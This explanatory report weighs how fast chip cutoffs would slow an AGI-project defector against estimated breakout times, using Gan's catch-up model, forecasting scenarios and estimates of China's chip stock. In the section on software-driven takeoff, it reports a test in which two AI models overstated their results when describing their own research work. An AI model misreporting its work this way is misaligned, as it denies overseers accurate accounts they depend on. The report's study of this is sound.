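# How fast chip cutoffs and sanctions work compared with how fast a defector could reach AGI

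## Background: cutting off chips as a punishment

A chip cutoff is a ban on supplying a country with the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has imposed a partial one on China since 2022. Some proposals for governing AI internationally would have other countries stop selling chips to a country as punishment if it leaves a joint project to build very powerful AI or secretly breaks an agreement to hold AI back. Whether the threat deters anyone depends largely on how quickly a cutoff would slow the punished country down. That country keeps the chips it already owns, so if it is close enough to its goal, it may get there before the ban has much effect.

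### Joint projects, agreements and defectors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a demanding one, AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, and more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. It also defines an international AGI project as an effort, sponsored and meaningfully overseen by several governments, to build such AI. Earlier writers often had the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN in mind as models. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a less familiar model in Intelsat, the international organisation that countries founded to run a global satellite network.

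The founding members in Forethought's plan would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are almost essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would give up frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) outside the project, and in return they could buy the best chips. A country that did its own frontier training would lose all AI-related trade. Several of the countries best placed to enforce this cutoff are founding members.

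Other proposals aim to prevent dangerous AI instead of building it jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and keeps all sizeable groups of AI chips under inspection. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. It also includes export controls (rules requiring a government licence to sell listed goods or services abroad), mainly against states outside the agreement.

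A defector is a member that leaves a joint project, or secretly breaks an agreement on AI, and develops frontier AI alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries as a small game that shows why a country might defect. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race, but a country that defects while the other fails to respond gets 3.2. Punishment has to reduce that 3.2 to below 2.5, which it can do only if it arrives before the outcome is decided.

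Nuclear arms control has a similar punishment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that states that violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. A chip cutoff goes somewhat further, because it takes away both a benefit and the main input to the forbidden activity. Losing the input probably matters more, because a government that expects a lasting advantage over everyone else may accept a few bad years of trade. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes for this reason that enforcement would need to be very strong.

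### Why chips are the lever

Compute means both the chips that train and run AI and the amount of calculation they do. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives four reasons why governments can control AI through compute: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of chips are detectable, chips are easy to count, and the supply chain is concentrated. Ideas have none of these properties. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also contrasts compute, which is physical, with algorithms and know-how, which spread through papers, conversations and the outputs of other companies' models.

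Analysts measure a collection of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. In the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, one unit is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The unit ignores memory and networking, which also affect how useful a chip is, though Scher and colleagues think these matter less than raw speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Even the smallest of the five American developers in that comparison, SpaceXAI, used about 615,000, which is too many to assemble from spare parts.

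Barnett and Scher also list weaknesses in controlling chips: a country can eventually make its own, chips can be untracked or scattered over many sites, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. CNAS cites an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability every eight months. If a defector shared in that progress, after two years it could use the same chips to train a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start. But some of that progress comes from experiments that need compute, so a country short of chips might not keep up.

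### The supply chain

An AI chip passes through companies in several countries before anyone trains a model on it.

- Nvidia, in California, designs the largest share. Its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), and those of Google and Amazon make up most of the rest. All three companies are American, so Washington can demand a licence for any export.
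- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs. Taiwan's government can stop shipments directly. Washington can do so at one remove, because TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains, and because American law reaches foreign goods made with American technology.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and nobody else sells the most advanced kind. The Dutch government licenses their export. Much of the other chipmaking equipment (machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material) comes from American and Japanese firms, which answer to their own governments.
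- SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their shares of second-quarter revenue at 50%, 33% and 18%. The first two are South Korean and the third is American, so Seoul and Washington together can shut off almost the whole supply.
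- Server makers mount the finished chips in racks. This work involves many more companies and countries, and a server can change hands several times before anyone switches it on. American licence rules follow the chips, but in practice Washington needs help from the customs services of the countries they pass through.
- Data centres house the servers. The host government can inspect them or cut their power. A customer elsewhere can still use the chips over the internet, usually by renting them from a cloud company. This is remote access, and only the governments with authority over the data centre or the cloud company can end it.

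Only the US government has some control over every step. Even at the last step, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But a thorough cutoff also needs cooperation from the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments, and a refusal by any one of them can leave a large gap.

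The steps also differ in how soon a ban would be felt. A ban on finished chips stops deliveries at once, while a ban on lithography machines leaves existing chip factories running and limits what the defector can build later. Scher and colleagues' treaty reflects this difference. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling chipmaking equipment would require Washington and Beijing to agree, after weighing the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. A cutoff is much less of a threat to a member with a complete chip industry of its own.

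### Stock, flow and the timing test

A country's stock is the chips it already has, and its flow is the new chips it receives each month. A cutoff affects the flow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Any large member of a joint project would have a good part of that stock on its own soil.

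In a hypothetical example, a defector has one million H100-equivalents and is adding 50,000 a month when a ban stops its supply. Six months later it still has one million, 23% fewer than the 1.3 million it would have had without the ban. If the supply would otherwise have stayed constant, the ban would take 20 months to leave the defector with half the chips it would have had. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the defector's supply had grown at that rate, the defector would reach that point after about 12 months. A cutoff therefore hurts a defector sooner when chip production is growing fast, because old stock loses its importance faster.

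Cutting a defector's chip supply also slows its research less than proportionally. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the pace. Under that assumption, a defector with half the chips it would otherwise have had still works at about 71% of the pace.

The delay that matters is the bite lag, which is the time from the decision to cut off chips until the defector's AI research is measurably slower than it would otherwise have been. Stockpiles, smuggling, remote access and domestic chipmaking can lengthen it.

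The speed of a cutoff has to be compared with breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. Barnett and Scher use it for the time an actor would need to carry out some prohibited AI activity, such as building a secret data centre. Judging a cutoff requires a longer span, from the start of defection to transformative capability, meaning AI strong enough to give its holder a lasting strategic advantage. Writers set that threshold at quite different levels, so their estimates of breakout time differ. A related measure is catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach the level of a leader that has stopped advancing. It can be much shorter than breakout time, because a follower that matches a paused leader may still be well short of transformative AI.

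The threat of a cutoff can then work only if

detection time + decision time + bite lag < breakout time.

Gan uses a similar condition, in which the time to detect a secret advance plus the time to respond must be less than the follower's catch-up time. There, the other country responds by restarting its own AI programme, which helps as soon as the programme is running. A cutoff helps only once the defector's chips run short, so the condition above has an extra term for that delay.

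Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose detection takes three months, the decision takes one month and the bite lag is 12 months, against a breakout time of 24 months. The cutoff bites in month 16, when the defector has eight months of work left. If the defector continues at 71% of its former pace, that work takes a little over 11 months, so the punishment has delayed it by about three months. The delay might help the other members a lot if they can use the time, but very little otherwise. To keep the defector short of transformative capability, a cutoff has to bite early and slow the defector more and more over time.

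Detection time depends on inspectors and intelligence services, and decision time depends on politics. Both are given inputs to the comparison. Evidence on chips and AI progress can help estimate the bite lag and the breakout time.

### China as the test case

Nearly all the evidence on how long a chip cutoff takes to have an effect comes from China, the only large AI power that has faced one. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and of AI chips from 2022, and CNAS records that it tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years. The controls cover both the chips and the machines for making them, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes, so China's experience is evidence about both losing imports and trying to replace them. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the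 United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

However, China was a rival, not a defector, since it had joined no AGI project and broken no agreement on AI. The controls also came in stages, which gave it warning. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes some of the ways China used that time. Chinese companies bought about 790,000 of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, versions modified for the Chinese market, before a 2023 ban ended the sales. Huawei set out to remove American components from its supply chain. In 2022, the government began pooling computing power in a national network.

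A defector that faced a sudden and complete ban would have no such interval once the ban began. But it would choose when to defect, and it could prepare for years beforehand. How much it could hide would depend on the agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require each member to update a register of its chips every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead, so building a large secret stockpile would be risky.

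The American controls were also far from total. CSIS projected that Chinese buyers would receive 1.9 million H20 and B20 chips, more models made for the Chinese market, over 2024 and 2025. A coalition that sold a defector no chips should see results sooner than the United States did. But the defector would probably start from a stronger position than China did. As a member, it could have bought the best chips freely, and Forethought would spread the project's own data centres across the founding members, where a host government might seize them. To guard against this, Forethought proposes fitting the data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member can use.

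Forethought had the US government in mind for those switches, and the Chinese precedent is least useful for that case. If the United States defected, it would keep most of the world's AI compute and the leading chip designers. A cutoff would then depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could refuse to deliver chips, memory and lithography machines. No group of countries has ever tried that against the United States.

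## How long a breakout to transformative AI might take

Breakout time depends on how capable the defector's best model is on the first day, how much compute the defector has, and how much it can copy from everyone else. The United States would be a hard defector to stop partly because it already leads in AI. A country six months behind would have more catching up to do, and a secret project with a small fraction of the world's chips would progress more slowly.

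The length of a breakout also depends on which capability marks its end. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, uses a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which the group defines as the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes two later milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which fully automates AI research, and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Takeoff is the period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. TED-AI is the closest of these milestones to transformative capability, though it does not guarantee its owner a lasting strategic advantage.

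### How far behind a follower is

Most estimates put China about six months behind the United States in AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire discusses Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. Its developer, Moonshot, claimed it was comparable to the best American models, but a joint US and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates China's lag at 6–9 months. The AI Futures Project has raised its estimate from 3–6 months in an older post to 4–8 months.

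These are all raw leads, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catching up with a leader that has stopped can take longer, because a follower makes some of its progress by copying and the leader is no longer producing anything new to copy.

### Gan's model of catching up

Gan's pause model deals with exactly this difference. It measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. The leader advances according to a simple law:

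speed of progress = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

Here φ(F) is research productivity, the progress a given amount of compute yields when researchers have a model of capability F to help them. Gan assumes it rises tenfold over takeoff. The exponent ε sets how strongly compute matters, and ε = ½ gives the square-root rule. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so under this rule research capacity doubles every year.

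Gan then scales everything so that takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, the AI Futures Project's figure. The leader needs about 15 months to get halfway and about three more to finish.

The choice of ½ fits at least one other estimate. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87. Neither estimate is a measurement, so the match shows only that the two writers make similar assumptions.

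The follower has two sources of progress:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research progresses by the same kind of law as the leader's, but from a weaker base. The second term is diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leader. The constant δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, which is 10.6% in the main calibration. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

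Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace when the leader halts. At first it gains quickly, because there is a lot to copy. But diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, so it contributes less every month, and near the end the follower has only its own research. If the speed of that research is a constant a, and the gap at the halt is G, the follower catches up after

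T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a.

The ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt is u. The time the follower needs to catch up, T, is the raw lead multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. With no diffusion, this multiplier is 1, so a follower six months behind needs six months. When u is about 3.9, the multiplier is 2, and the same follower needs 12 months. It takes a little under four months to close the first half of the gap and more than eight to close the second.

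Gan works backwards from this formula to find the values of u that fit the AI Futures Project's estimates of the raw lead (four to eight months) and the catch-up time (about 12 months). Diffusion must provide 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. The full model, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81% for a six-month lead. Nobody has observed this share. It is inferred from judgments about the lead and the catch-up time, so if either is wrong, the share is wrong too.

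The 12 months also shrink during a pause. Both countries' models stay frozen while their data centres keep growing, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to close the same gap. It needs 8.6 months to reach the halted leader after a one-year pause, and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. A follower with the leader's compute from the start and no diffusion needs only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, because it now has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

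### Catching up and breaking out

These are outputs of a scenario, and Gan labels the inputs as illustrative. Using the 12 months as a breakout time in the timing test would also be a mistake, because in the baseline the follower can overtake the leader and still lose the race. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, the leader restarts from behind and still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

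Gan does not report how long the follower would take if the leader never restarted, but the published parameters imply about 48 months. The same defector therefore has a catch-up time of one year and a breakout time of about four years. Which number matters depends on what the defector could do with a temporary lead. A country that could use a slightly better model to cripple its rivals' computer networks might need only the one-year catch-up time.

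The four-year estimate is probably too long, however. Under the square-root rule, a follower doing research at 13% of the leader's pace has about 1/58 of the leader's research compute, and real gaps look much smaller. Parrack puts the national American compute advantage over China at about nine to one, and Freedom Frequency puts it at about seven to one. In Gan's model, a follower doing research at 42% of the leader's pace catches up in 7.6 months. Parrack's handicap for a single lab implies a pace of 53%, at which catch-up would take about seven months and the whole breakout a little over two years.

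A government could narrow the gap further by pooling its chips. The AI Futures Project argues that the relevant measure is the compute in a single project, and that the United States and China both spread theirs over many companies. In its older figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. China's national share of about 10% would have rivalled OpenAI's if it had been pooled in one project. A defector that pooled its chips this way would be closer to Gan's follower that catches up in 4.4 months than to the baseline follower.

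### How much a defector can copy

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers some direct evidence on how AI advances spread, looking at whether labs with a tenth of the compute can keep up by copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

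Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need a training run, which might take three months. Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out what works even when they copy others.

Distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps more. It takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) can be enough to distil the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

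A known defector would lose much of this, because the other members could stop selling it access to their models and stop publishing, and a leader can always keep its best model private. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up from 12 months to 14.9. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

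Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives copying a larger role. In its account of Chinese strategy, smuggled chips and stolen technology could keep the gap with America to one or two years instead of four or five. The estimate combines the two, so it does not show how much copying would achieve without the smuggled chips.

### Equals and thieves

When two countries pause at the same level, whichever cheats is ahead at once, so the time that matters is how long it needs to build a decisive lead. If nothing short of TED-AI would be decisive, Gan's model puts that time at 18 months for a country that cheats at the start of the pause, 11.2 months after one year and 6.5 months after two. After three years it is under four months, because data centres will have doubled six times by then.

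A long pause can make a breakout faster if chip production continues during it. This is a criticism of Plan A, the plan recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040 but lets compute keep growing. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the same group, reports that Tom Davidson calls the accumulating chips "dry tinder" because a government that left the deal could quickly redirect them to capability research. The follow-up suggests that a different version of the plan could restrain AI mainly by limiting compute.

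A thief who steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) also starts level with the leader in capability. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another state could steal it overnight, and adds that frontier labs are not on course to secure themselves against a state. But the thief does not get the leader's chips, so its own data centres limit how many copies of the model it can run as automated researchers, and it has to run its experiments there too.

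Gan's equations make it possible to estimate how much the theft is worth if the other countries stay halted:

- A thief with as much compute as the leader reaches TED-AI in 18 months, like any other equal.
- With Parrack's 1.9-fold handicap in research speed, it needs about 26 months.
- With the own research of the baseline follower, it needs about 47 months.

The last figure is only a month less than the same follower needs without stealing anything. The theft saves a year of catching up, but the thief then starts the hard part a year earlier, with a quarter of the compute it would have a year later, and makes very little progress with so little compute. So stolen weights remove almost all of the catch-up time but shorten the breakout much less, at least in a model where compute grows this fast.

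A country that leaves a joint project may start in the same position as one that stole the best model. It helped build the model and could have a copy, but many of the chips that trained it are in other members' territory. A country that leaves late in takeoff has much less left to do. If it was already halfway along Gan's scale and had the leader's compute, it would need about three months to cover the rest.

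### Small hidden projects

A secret project usually starts with good models and very few chips. In one branch of *AI 2040*, a hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The hidden project seems to reach TED-AI only around 2043 and superintelligence around a year later. Without a deal, the AI Futures Project puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030.

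In the scenario, the hidden project needs more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one, because it is short of chips. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. The project has 1/200 of the compute used for AI research worldwide. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, the project would need about 14 years to match one year of open racing. But no single company in an open race has all the research compute. Compared with a leader that had a fifth of it, the hidden project would be only about six times slower.

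It could also be larger. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation, if it began a year before the deal. The central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the project later. Three times the chips would make research about 1.7 times as fast, which would cut 13 years to seven or eight. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 200 million chips would be 3 million, and a project that somehow gathered all of them might need a little over five years.

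Better algorithms are the larger uncertainty. Plan A makes research public, so a hidden project could read about every improvement. To limit this risk, the plan would hold back algorithmic progress and have the permitted projects advance mainly by adding compute, which a hidden project cannot copy. The group's members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very unsure. They say such projects are much more worrying if the deal begins at the Automated Coder or later. The hidden project would then start with an AI that can already do much of the research.

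### Whether software alone could be enough

Every estimate so far gives compute a large role. A breakout could be much faster if better software can drive takeoff on a fixed stock of chips. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier work by the same forecasters, calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves enormously within months or years, mainly by using compute more efficiently. The forecasters have since replaced that work with a newer model.

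In a breakout, an AI that can do AI research finds a better algorithm, which makes the same chips yield a more capable AI, and that AI finds the next algorithm sooner. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more effort. If research ability grows faster than the difficulty, progress accelerates even without new chips, and a cutoff imposed at that point would come too late to matter much. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows until more compute arrives.

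Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that several American companies are about to automate all of AI research, from designing algorithms to training and testing models. He expects that progress equal to the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which used to take three to six months, would then happen at least every 24 hours. That would be a speed-up of roughly 90 to 180 times, far more than Gan's tenfold rise in research productivity.

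The usual reply is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. Small experiments can mislead, because some methods work at small scale but fail at large scale, or the reverse. Epoch AI finds that experiments already take up most of the compute spending at AI labs. A million automated researchers sharing the same data centre would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

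*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this reply. It forecasts the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But the paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and rules out a software-only explosion from the start. The model shows what would follow if experiments were the bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that they are.

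Gan's law falls between the two positions. Productivity rises with capability, so progress accelerates even on fixed hardware, but more slowly. If compute were frozen on the first day, an equal would need about 32 months to complete takeoff instead of 18.

In Lifland's modelling, if companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later and TED-AI about 3.5 to 5 months later. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would set progress back by only two or three days. Progress in the model therefore depends much more on continuous research with the latest AI than on any particular training run. Both estimates are very uncertain.

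AI models did poorly on the best direct test so far of whether they can automate AI R&D. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

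This is evidence against the loop having closed by the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence about a breakout a year or two later, because it covers only one task, models have been improving quickly, and a government in a hurry would spend far more than thousands of dollars on experiments. It also suggests that inventing methods is harder for AI than doing the engineering around them, which would leave a defector dependent on its human researchers for longer.

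### When AGI arrives and how long a breakout takes

Forecasts of AGI's arrival differ by decades. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI 2040* says that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years.

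The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates, partly because its milestone is much harder to reach than Legg's. Its panel forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, and some members might give earlier dates now.

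Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive assume that everyone carries on as usual, while breakout time is counted from the day one country defects. If the median expert is right, a country that defected in 2027 would have more than 20 years of work ahead of it. Almost any cutoff would start to hurt the defector within that time, and the outcome would depend on whether it could learn to make its own chips.

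But few countries would defect then. A joint project aims to get close to AGI, and Plan A would pause AI at the level of top human experts, so in both cases countries would be most tempted to defect when little work remains. If AGI arrives later, that remaining work does not take longer. In Gan's model, the second half of takeoff lasts three months whether it begins in 2028 or 2048.

Breakout time and the expected date of AGI are still connected. People who expect AGI late often do so because they expect bottlenecks in experiments, data or the physical world, and the same bottlenecks would slow a breakout. Epoch AI's test gives their view some support. For deterrence, though, planning around the shorter breakout times seems wiser, because a cutoff designed for a four-year breakout fails against an 18-month one.

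The times from Gan's equations assume that the other countries stay halted and the defector's compute keeps doubling every six months. A working cutoff would prevent that doubling. A software-only intelligence explosion would shorten all of these times, perhaps by a lot.

| Starting point | Time to match a halted leader | Time to TED-AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in capability and compute | None | 18 months; 6.5 after a two-year pause | Gan, using the AI Futures Project's takeoff |
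| Six months behind, equal compute | 4.4 months | About 20 months | Gan; second figure calculated from the model |
| Six months behind, less compute | 7 to 12 months; 5.7 for the baseline follower after a two-year pause | About 28 to 48 months | Gan; lower figures use Parrack's handicap |
| Holder of frontier weights, less compute | Almost none | About 26 to 47 months | Calculated from Gan's model; lower figure uses Parrack's handicap |
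| Hidden project with 0.5 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Starts near the frontier | About 7 to 13 years | AI Futures Project's scenario; lower figure from the square-root rule |

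## What a ban leaves in place: installed chips, orders in transit and stockpiles

After a ban on sales, the defector still receives and installs chips that have already left the factory, so its compute keeps growing for a while. The defector may also have stockpiled chips in preparation.

### From signature to a weaker model

An American chip ban can take legal effect immediately or after a delay. The US rule of 19 November 2026 on data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies took effect the day it was published. When the US announced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory exports in December 2024, suppliers had about a month before the rules took effect. American export rules often include a savings clause, which lets goods already on a ship or aircraft finish their journey.

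Nervous suppliers can stop orders faster than the law requires. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes the industry's reaction by 4 December, 15 days after the new rule. Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks had paused loans for related projects. A coalition that agreed on a cutoff could probably stop most deliveries to a defector within a few weeks.

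Those imposing a ban would have much less control over chips already in a distributor's warehouse on the defector's territory. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips are in storage in Hong Kong. Washington allows the sales, but Beijing has not approved large imports because it does not want to depend on American technology. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so China could add roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents after a ban by letting the chips in.

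Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a chip can count as sold well before anyone can use it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts the time from delivery of the hardware to a working cluster at weeks or months. Assembly before delivery adds more time, probably weeks. A defector's usable compute could therefore keep rising for several months after the last shipment if it has a large backlog of undelivered or unopened servers.

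Training takes longer than any of this. An informal 2025 estimate allows 6 to 12 months to procure and install AI chips, then another 6 to 18 months to develop, train and refine a model on them. The overall estimate is that controls on AI chips take roughly one to two years to affect AI systems, but the two ranges add up to 12 to 30 months, so it could take longer than two years.

That estimate counts from when a customer places a new order. If a ban also cancels existing orders, the defector loses chips that it would have switched on within weeks, so the ban affects its hardware much sooner. If the ban exempts existing orders, the defector keeps receiving chips for most of the 6 to 12 months.

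Controls on chipmaking equipment take years longer to work than controls on finished chips. By the same estimate, equipment controls that began in 2025 would reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect AI models one to two years after that, in about 2030. The machines go into a factory that takes two to three years to build even in Taiwan, and the factory then has to make chips before anyone can train a model on them. China has never been able to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and have been banned from export to China since 2019. By 2023 the lack of them was clearly limiting SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Controls on memory and chip-design software probably take longer to work than controls on finished chips but less time than controls on equipment.

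An equipment ban that starts on the day of defection would therefore barely slow an 18-month breakout. A ban imposed in advance matters because it determines whether the defector has a chip industry to fall back on.

### Why running models suffers before training does

A ban affects inference, the running of finished models, sooner than training. A chip can serve users on the day it joins a cluster, so a missed delivery immediately leaves the company with less capacity, while a missing training chip shows up only months later, when a model comes out late or weaker than planned. Demand for inference also grows quickly. The second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an investigation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts the growth in worldwide AI use at roughly fivefold a year, measured in tokens. A country with a fixed number of chips would soon have to ration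 access.

ChinaTalk estimates that China needs far fewer chips for training AI models than for running them for users. The estimate starts from the 2.8 million H800 hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model, raises that by half for suspected underreporting, and adds the estimated needs of other Chinese developers, for a total of about 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that requires about 128,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 431,000 for inference. A government could therefore protect training for a long time by taking chips away from ordinary users.

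But the chips are not fully interchangeable. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese training clusters need the country's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells (Nvidia's newer generation). According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, while Beijing wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference. If that policy works, a ban on Nvidia chips would hurt inference first but might do more lasting damage to training, where Chinese chips are a poorer substitute.

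The distinction matters less once AI does most of the research. Automated researchers are models that need inference compute to run, so a shortage of it limits how many can work at once. A defector late in takeoff would probably feel the effects of a cutoff sooner than one that still relied on human scientists, who need chips mainly for experiments and training.

### How many chips China already has

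In the first part of its investigation, ChinaTalk tries to count every chip China has obtained up to roughly the end of 2025. It converts each chip model to H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed at 8-bit precision with an H100's.

| Source of the compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
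| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips come largely from company reports and are fairly solid, although nobody outside China knows how close Chinese chips come to their advertised speed. The other two come from simulations that draw each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, and they are sensitive to new evidence. For example, ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting about $2.5 billion in servers.

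Foreign governments could end the rentals without acting inside China, but a sales ban would not remove the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in the country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher central estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, which would bring the stock inside China to about 2 million. For comparison, OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would increase China's stock by about a third.

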